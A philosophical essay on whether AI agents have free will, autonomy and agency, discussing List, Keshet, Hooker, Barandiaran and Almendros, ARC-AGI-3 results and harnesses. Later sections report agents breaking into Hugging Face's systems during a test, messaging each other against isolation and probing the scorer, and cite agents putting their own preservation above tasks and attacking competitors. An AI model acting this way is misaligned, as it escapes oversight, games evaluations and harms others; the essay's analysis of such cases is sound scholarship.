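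3. It has causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and similar states make the difference to what it does.

List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does. Dennett sometimes treats having beliefs and desires as nothing more than being predictable in terms of them. List treats successful explanations only as evidence, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

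Critics of applying the first condition to language models point out that a model may give different users different answers, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model to predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found some relevant evidence in 2023 by identifying individual artificial neurons that reliably encode places and times.

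Causal control requires two counterfactuals to be true. The bug-fixing agent's goal of making the tests pass controls its edit if the agent wouldn't have made the edit without that goal and would still have made it with the same goal in similar circumstances. Engineers can test both by changing the instructions or rearranging the files.

The second condition is the most controversial, since the agent's calculations may be deterministic. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose that an agent trying to find a bug is in one of two detailed states, and that state 1 always leads it to run the tests and state 2 always leads it to read the error log. A description in terms of the agent's goals doesn't distinguish the two states. The detailed state therefore determines what the agent does next, but the goal alone leaves both actions possible. List holds that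 free will needs alternatives at the level of goals and choices.

The same reasoning would imply that the weather has alternatives, because a rough description of today's weather is compatible with both rain and sunshine tomorrow. List can exclude the weather because it has no goals. He also excludes thermostats and chess computers, because we can explain what they do equally well, and arguably more simply, without mentioning choice. But neither answer explains how an agent that is actually in state 1 could read the error log. Van Inwagen's argument was about that kind of ability, so List's account is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts the argument. It does show that a compatibilist who grants free will to people on these grounds can't deny it to a machine just because its algorithms are deterministic.

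List doesn't claim that any current system has free will. The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela goes further in a 2025 article, using two examples: Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. He argues that we can't understand what either does without supposing that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will and doesn't claim that the agents are conscious or have "physical free will". List avoids distinguishing functional from physical free will because doing so makes the functional kind look lesser, whereas he thinks free will was never a physical notion.

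Keshet objects that treating a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make them meaningful to the system. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a freezing room is faulty, but it isn't mistaken about anything, because only its users understand the number. He thinks a language model's output likewise gets its meaning from people. In one conversation a model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a defence of breaking them, without regarding either as a commitment.

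People contradict themselves too, but someone who has made a promise can usually be persuaded that it binds them. A language-model agent can also find a contradiction in its notes and correct it. The question is whether the agent takes a position of its own in doing so, or only produces the text that such a position would lead to. Keshet's description of how models generate tokens doesn't answer this, just as a description of nerve cells wouldn't answer it for people.

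*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects instead that List's conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without human intervention. On this view, free will also requires the ability to revise ultimate goals, which depends on consciousness and on emotions such as guilt and pride. Part of the evidence is that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious, but this finding is about people's beliefs and doesn't show that revising a goal requires feelings.

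### Autonomy as freedom from supervision

Engineers and regulators who call an AI system autonomous usually mean that it can work without somebody directing or checking each step, not that it is causally independent. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, attribute this kind of autonomy to language models, while noting that users first define the models' goals.

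Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt their autonomy scale from one that engineers use for self-driving cars. The "principal" in their scale is whoever directs the system, usually a person or group.

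| Level of autonomy | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Controls everything |
| A.1, restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2, partial | Carries out a range of tasks | Stays ready to take over at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Does most tasks independently | Provides input for critical decisions |
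| A.4, high | Does all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Oversees it in other circumstances |
| A.5, full | Does all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

A programmer could raise the bug-fixing agent's level in a minute by letting it run commands without asking permission. The model would be the same, and its actions would have the same kinds of causes as before. Conversely, a prisoner under constant guard has very little freedom from supervision, but she has whatever metaphysical independence other people have.

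Autonomy in this sense also differs from power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "efficacy" for an agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment, which depends partly on its tools and on where it operates. They give the same efficacy rating to an agent with few powers in the physical world and one with moderate powers that can affect the world only through people. They regard full autonomy as undesirable unless developers have strictly limited what the system can do and made sure it is aligned with human aims.

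A company might let AI agents lead much of its research under human supervision. This would show how the company divides work between people and machines, but it wouldn't be evidence that anything the agents do lacks a prior cause.

### Who is responsible

Suppose the agent unexpectedly deletes a customer's records while fixing the bug. Keshet holds that responsibility for such systems stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them, because the systems have no commitments of their own. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* reaches the same conclusion and warns that developers could otherwise escape blame by claiming the system made the decision.

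The agent's lack of originality can't be the reason its developers are responsible for what it does. If responsibility always passed from an agent to whatever had shaped it, it would pass from the developers to their parents and teachers, and nobody would be responsible for anything. A better reason for not blaming the agent is that it may lack the capacities that responsibility requires. List thinks moral responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will, which is why animals that can choose are still not to blame.

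It also doesn't follow that some human being must be to blame. If lightning had destroyed the records, there might have been nobody to blame at all. Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 article, "The responsibility gap", that machines which learn create cases like this. In outline, his argument is:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
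2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't, in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. They are therefore not responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, so nobody is.

Nyholm's account of human-robot collaboration suggests one reply, since people can be responsible for how they start, supervise and manage a machine's work. Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies.

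The first premise also seems too strong. Someone who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is responsible for taking the risk. Similarly, a programmer who gave the agent unrestricted access to customer records and kept no backup can be responsible for their loss without foreseeing how it would happen. The same reasoning covers many of the cases that worried Matthias, and probably most of those where a company knew its system sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

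It doesn't cover a case in which everyone took reasonable care. The law can still make a company pay for the damage, as it sometimes does when nobody was at fault, but that doesn't mean the company is to blame. Some harm from artificial agents may therefore be nobody's fault, as some harm from well-made medicines already is.

Attributing free will to an agent needn't absolve its developers. A manager who orders an employee to falsify accounts is no less guilty because the employee could have refused. Diana, who designed Ernie to bring about an event thirty years later, is responsible for that event whether or not Ernie is. Unlike her, developers rarely know what their agents will do, so their blame depends mainly on what they could have foreseen and prevented. Martela also wants developers to take more care over morality as their agents gain freedom. According to Aalto University's *AI meets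 the conditions for having free will*, he thinks developers pass their own moral convictions on to the systems they build.

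## Whether artificial agents have the flexibility that agency requires

Naturalists think a system can be an agent even if everything it does has causes in its training and prompts, since a bacterium's swimming has causes too. They ask whether the system can vary its behaviour to serve goals, and many also ask whether those goals are its own. They disagree about the answers to both questions for artificial systems.

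Part of the disagreement is about whether to look at how a system is built or at how it behaves. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong compares the first approach to a physiologist's and the second to a field biologist's. The physiologist studies how things that everyone accepts as agents are built, and asks what else is built that way. The field biologist watches an unfamiliar creature and asks whether anyone could make sense of its behaviour without treating it as an agent. Hooker works like the physiologist and Fulda more like the field biologist, so they could agree on every fact about a language-model agent and still disagree about whether it has agency.

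### What organisms have and machines lack

Hooker wrote in 2009 that no robots were truly autonomous in his biological sense. Roboticists called some machines autonomous agents, but they usually judged a machine by how well it did a single task. No robot rebuilt itself or had anything that worked like hunger in an animal.

Hooker also thought that artificial intelligence had made little progress on what he called open problems. Dividing a pie equally among four people is a closed problem, because the question is clear and anyone can check the answer. Someone who wants to throw a good party or become a mature adult doesn't know at the start what would count as success, and has to find out by trying things. Hooker directed this criticism at traditional systems that apply formal rules, a different method from the one language models use. He gave credit to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose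 insect-like machines had quickly got better at finding their way around a changing environment.

One of Hooker's examples of solving an open problem is a detective investigating a murder. The clues suggest what sort of person the murderer is, and the detective uses this profile to decide where to look next. A receipt might shift the search from the victim's lovers to business creditors, and what the detective finds there improves the profile. The bug-fixing agent works similarly. An error message might suggest a problem with dates, so the agent searches for the files that handle dates and finds that one of them misreads time zones. This looks like progress on open problems, though fixing a bug that has been reported with a set of tests is a more closed problem than solving a murder, and a far more closed one than growing up.

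Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, denies that progress of this kind could ever turn an algorithm into an agent. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms:

- Organisms make themselves, so nobody gave them their primary goal of staying alive. An algorithm's goals always come from outside.
- An organism's code and its physical material form a single whole, whereas engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can.
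- Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and it isn't clear what the problems are. Algorithms live in a small world of well-defined data.

Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

The claim about small worlds matters most for flexibility, but it is less plausible now than when it was made. An agent that searches the web or works on a company's software encounters information that is incomplete, sometimes wrong, and new to its developers. Jaeger could reply that everything still reaches the model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but an animal's world isn't small just because everything it perceives reaches its brain as nerve impulses.

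The separation of software from hardware matters only if agency depends on a particular material. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that it does. People can make a hammer from various materials, but a cell's functions are inseparable from its proteins and membranes. They conclude that cells can have minimal agency and that machines probably can't. They don't count even viruses as agents, because a virus can't do anything without a host cell. They also think that if a machine's maker would judge whether its action had succeeded, the agency belongs to the maker.

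In *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018), Anne Sophie Meincke accepts that existing robots differ from organisms in important ways but rejects the claim that agency requires metabolism. She thinks neither evidence nor the concept of agency justifies inferring what agency must be like from what it is like in the agents we know. This seems right. In 1900, everything that could play chess had a metabolism, but it would have been wrong to conclude that chess required one. Meincke's point still leaves open whether agency requires something that metabolism provides, such as having something to lose. If it does, a machine would have to get it in another way.

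### Opposite verdicts from the same three conditions

Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed that an agent must be an individual, be the source of its interactions at least some of the time, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applied these conditions to AI systems in general and concluded that all such systems meet them. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the same conditions to language models and concluded that the models are not autonomous agents.

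- On individuality, Longin says that a system's hardware or software marks it off from its surroundings, and that a program made to interact with those surroundings must be able to tell itself apart from them. Barandiaran and Almendros reply in effect that this isn't enough, because people build and maintain the model and its own activity doesn't even affect it.
- On being the source of the interaction, Longin counts the computing resources a system spends and the changes that can be traced to it statistically. Barandiaran and Almendros regard a language model as basically reactive, since a prompt sets it going, but they allow that tools and memory partly change this.
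- On norms, Longin counts any goal that programmers have given a system, such as making fewer errors. Barandiaran and Almendros don't, because the measure of error comes from outside and the model is in no danger if it does badly.

Longin reads the conditions for agency too generously. He says that an agent's norms must come from the system itself, but then he accepts norms that came from its programmers. A pocket calculator would probably meet the conditions as he reads them. He takes the ease of meeting them as a sign that the conditions are too loose, but the looseness is mostly in how he applies them.

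Barandiaran and Almendros have a stronger case, but part of it concerns models without the additions that turn them into agents. Their main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model keeps no memory of the prompts it has answered. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They also say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it. But the bug-fixing agent runs the tests and, when one fails, goes back to its own edit without a person stepping in. The failed test is a prompt only in the sense that a stone prompts a cheetah by making it stumble.

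Barandiaran and Almendros also raise other objections that better performance would not answer. They call something an operation if its function is defined from outside, and an action if the agent defines it. A "task", in their terms, can be either. When a human translator and a language model each translate a letter, they do the same task, but only the translator acts. The model's output looks purposeful because the model learnt from texts that people wrote for their own purposes. On this view, flexibility alone could not make a language model an agent.

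### Agency as a profile of capacities

Other writers, including Longin himself, avoid a single verdict. He prefers a scale that runs from the three loose conditions at the bottom to fully intentional human action at the top. As a step in between, he suggests the simple grasp of other minds that lets young children work out what someone wants and where that person last saw it. He thought the systems of 2020 lacked this. A current language-model agent would probably predict that a colleague will look for a file where she left it, even if someone has since moved it. It is less certain that the agent is keeping track of what she believes, and not just answering a familiar kind of question.

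Chai and Railton, in a working paper they updated in July 2026, describe agency using seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

1. It represents its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. It has or acquires goals and directs its resources towards them.
3. It estimates how valuable each possible behaviour would be.
4. It chooses and starts a behaviour on the basis of such estimates.
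5. It plans a series of actions and monitors its progress.
6. It learns from differences between what it expected and what happened.
7. It does these things without outside control.

A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited they are. Both differ from a grain of sand in a current, even if the sand follows the same path.

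Leonard Dung proposes a similar profile in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024). Its dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin argues that systems which learn from rewards can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

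The bug-fixing agent would score far above the larva on planning, and probably on representation and learning too. Yet the larva will die if it never finds a place to settle, and none of the seven capacities covers this. A profile is more informative than a yes or no about what a system can do, but it doesn't answer organisational theorists, who think that a system with nothing at stake isn't an agent, however well it plans.

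Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, objects to treating agency as a sum of components. In his example, a personal assistant receives, within a short time, a critical warning from a computer system at work, family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should probably come first, unless the family writes that a child is on the way to hospital. An assistant with excellent memory and planning could still interrupt at the wrong moment. Most current systems avoid this difficulty because a request or a schedule triggers them. A cheetah faces it all day because it has to decide whether to hunt, rest or guard its cubs. Tests that set a problem in advance don't measure this kind of flexibility.

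### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is one of the most demanding tests of how AI systems explore unfamiliar surroundings. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the controls do or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with humans, so trying everything at random results in a low score.

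In a game of this sort, one button might move a yellow square to the left. Each move also shortens a green bar at the top of the screen, and touching a blue square restores it. The player has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. A good player might guess that the bar is a supply of moves, plan a route past the blue square, and then test whether reaching a gap in the wall ends the level.

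The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people can solve all of the environments. The paper's April revision lists the best AI score at the time of release as 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent on 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness on the same day.

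The March score could have been used to argue that artificial systems can't explore an unfamiliar environment, but that argument would have failed by September. The games still differ from the open problems that interest Hooker, such as becoming a mature adult. Each game's designer chose a small set of controls and a definite way to win, whereas nobody has fixed in advance what maturity requires. But a player that has to work out its own goal isn't solving a purely closed problem.

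### Changing what the controls do

Kenton and colleagues count as agents any systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to applying this test, because the same control can do different things in different games and a player has to adjust. An experimenter could apply it more directly by swapping two controls mid-game. A player repeating a memorised route would walk into a wall, while one watching the results would soon adjust which controls it used. Sperry's frogs never made the equivalent adjustment after their eyes were rotated.

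The same test works for the bug-fixing agent. Suppose an experimenter alters the command for saving a file so that it silently discards every change. The agent edits the file, runs the tests and gets the same error as before. If it then opens the file, finds its edit missing and saves it by another method, it has changed its behaviour because its old behaviour no longer achieved anything. Fulda's counterfactuals are even easier to check. The experimenter can put the fault in a different file, or ask for a description of the fault instead of a repair. Agents sometimes repeat a failed command many times, so experimenters have to measure how reliably any given agent passes.

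Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, base their definition of "functional agency" on this test. A system has functional agency if it can produce actions directed at an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A language model meets these conditions to some extent, but they rate its grasp of outcomes below a self-driving car's. The car models what steering and braking will do, while the language model has only learnt which responses go with which prompts. People do better than either because they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

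That rating is probably too low for the best systems of 2026. A system that meets an unfamiliar button in one of these games cannot know for certain what the button does from correlations in its training data, so it has to press the button and use the result. Miehling and colleagues say, though, that functional agency is autonomy in choosing means. A system can have a great deal of it while pursuing a goal that someone else chose.

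### Whether the agent is the model or the model with its harness

Astra's two scores differ by 37.2 percentage points, although the foundation tested the same model on the same games. Astra got the higher score with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, meaning the text and other information available to the model at each step. That score depended on both the model and the harness, which couldn't have played the games by itself, so The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026) is only half true.

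Which score to use depends on the question. The foundation treats the score with the Standard harness as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for comparing models from different companies. A measure of an agent's flexibility should include whatever the agent normally acts with. Without a harness, the model can't return to a problem after an hour or notice that an edit failed, because nothing stores what has happened and sends it back to the model.

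The best candidate for the agent is the model together with its harness, because the harness is more like part of a brain than like a notepad. When someone solves puzzles with a pencil and paper, we still say that the person solved them, even if they would have done much worse without the paper. But that person would still have a memory without it, whereas a model without its harness would have nothing to remember the last game with. Miehling and colleagues go further and argue that a whole system of models, tools and people can have capacities that none of its parts has.

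If the harness's programmers had written the solutions to the games into it, the flexibility would have been theirs. A general method of deciding what to keep in view doesn't raise this problem, because the model still has to work out each game.

The gap in the scores gives some support to the doubts about individuality. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say whether the system in GPT's case is the text being processed, the network that transforms it, or the hardware, which runs the same way regardless of the text. An engineer can give a model a new harness in an afternoon, or run a thousand copies at once, each with its own notes. Engineers set the boundary of an artificial agent, unlike that of a cell, and can change it whenever they like.

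### Means that nobody assigned

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack.

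Nobody had assigned the agents these means. In Fulda's terms, they showed plasticity, since they left the expected route and found another. This kind of flexibility does not guarantee that a system will do what people want.

METR said that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI presumably didn't intend the agents to have this interest. A likely explanation is that training produced it, because finding out what a scorer counts helps to get high scores in a great many tasks, though METR's finding doesn't establish this. If so, the agents acquired the interest much as stags acquired an interest in mates, without anyone intending it.

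This is awkward for Jaeger, who says that an algorithm acts only on behalf of a person or an organisation, and for Soto and Sonnenschein, who think that a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made it. It is hard to see on whose behalf the agents were studying the scorer. The sceptics' best reply is that the agents were still trying to do well in a test that people had set, and had only gone about it in an unwelcome way. If so, people assigned the goal, and the agents were independent only in how they pursued it.

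To help decide between these readings, researchers could tell some agents exactly how the scorer works and tell others that nobody will score them. If the agents lost interest in the scorer once it no longer helped them with the task, the interest was probably only a means of doing the task. If they kept investigating the scorer at the expense of the task, the interest would look more like a goal that training had given them and no developer had chosen. Even then, an organisational theorist would want to know what difference reaching the goal made to the agents.

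### Self-maintenance and a stake in continuing

At present, a language-model agent seems to produce very little of what it needs to keep existing. The numbers that make up its trained model don't wear out with use, technicians replace the chips it runs on, and a company pays for the electricity. If the agent fails at a task, such as fixing a bug, it is no worse off. Someone could also leave it switched off for a year and find it unchanged. A dried-out tardigrade can wait a long time too, but it resumes rebuilding its body once it gets wet, whereas a language-model agent doesn't rebuild itself when someone switches it back on.

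Artificial agents can behave as though survival mattered to them. *OpenLife* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Masumori and Ikegami, who placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they had to gather resources. When resources were scarce, agents sometimes put their own preservation ahead of their assigned tasks, even attacking competitors. They may have picked this up from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive, but that wouldn't by itself show that nothing was at stake for the agents. A more serious reason for doubt is that the researchers' rules determine what an agent in a simulation needs and what happens when it runs out.

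*OpenLife* proposes taking such agents out of simulations. It argues that researchers can now place an agent driven by self-maintenance in the real world, because language-model agents can use files and online services, run code and, increasingly, make payments. If an agent had to earn the rent for the computer it ran on, it would have to find work that people would pay for, keep some money in reserve and perhaps choose a cheaper computer in a bad month. Its activity would then help to keep it active, which is what Hooker means when he counts a business firm as autonomous.

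Soto and Sonnenschein would object that the agent still couldn't make its own hardware. People can't make all of their own amino acids either, so an agent needn't produce everything it depends on. But the difference is very large, because people build their own cells from what they eat, while the agent would build none of its computer.

A deeper difficulty is that the agent's need would be easy to remove. Its owner could pay the rent, and the agent would be safe without doing anything. Even if it ran out of money and stopped, it could be restarted from a saved copy. A cell has no saved copy, and nobody can remove its need for energy. The agent would have a stake in continuing only to the extent that its owner let it depend on its own earnings and kept no copy. This stake is weaker than an organism's but greater than a missile's.

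### Learning during use

Barandiaran and Almendros allow that an agent's identity can consist of habits instead of metabolism. Habits shape what the agent does and grow stronger each time it acts on them. For example, someone who writes philosophy every day comes to think of herself as a philosopher, and then cares whether an argument is any good. Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's parameters, so nothing it does can form it in this way. This leaves open whether an agent that learnt during use would deserve a different verdict.

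Most language-model agents already learn within a task by using earlier results to guide later steps. Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation. Their second level, parametric adaptation, changes the rule that connects situations to actions, as when a robotic gripper adjusts its grasp because one part has become less responsive. Their highest level is reflective adaptation, in which someone gives up a whole strategy, for example by abandoning trial and error and looking for a rule. A harness that stores notes between tasks falls somewhere between the first two levels, because it leaves the model unchanged but affects what the agent as a whole will do next time.

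Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes a note after each repair and reads its notes before the next. After early successes with small edits, it recommends them in its notes, so it makes more of them and has more successes to record. Another agent that started with the same model but worked on different software might come to prefer rewriting whole files. Each would have a way of working that came from its own history and that its own activity sustained. If the notes count as part of the agent, its activity does affect it, and Barandiaran and Almendros would have less reason to deny that it is an individual. Hooker's objection would remain, because the notes don't repair or power anything.

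But such a pattern, like a smoking habit, needn't benefit the agent that has it. If the agent once recorded that the tests were too slow to be worth running, it might stop running them and never find out that somebody had made them faster. That habit would be as stable as the useful one, and even if it was bad for the programmer, nothing in the agent's organisation would make it bad for the agent. Learning during use therefore makes an agent more flexible and more of an individual without making anything good or bad for it. This conclusion would be harder to defend for an agent that had to pay for its own computing and kept notes on how to do so, because what it learnt would then affect whether it kept running.
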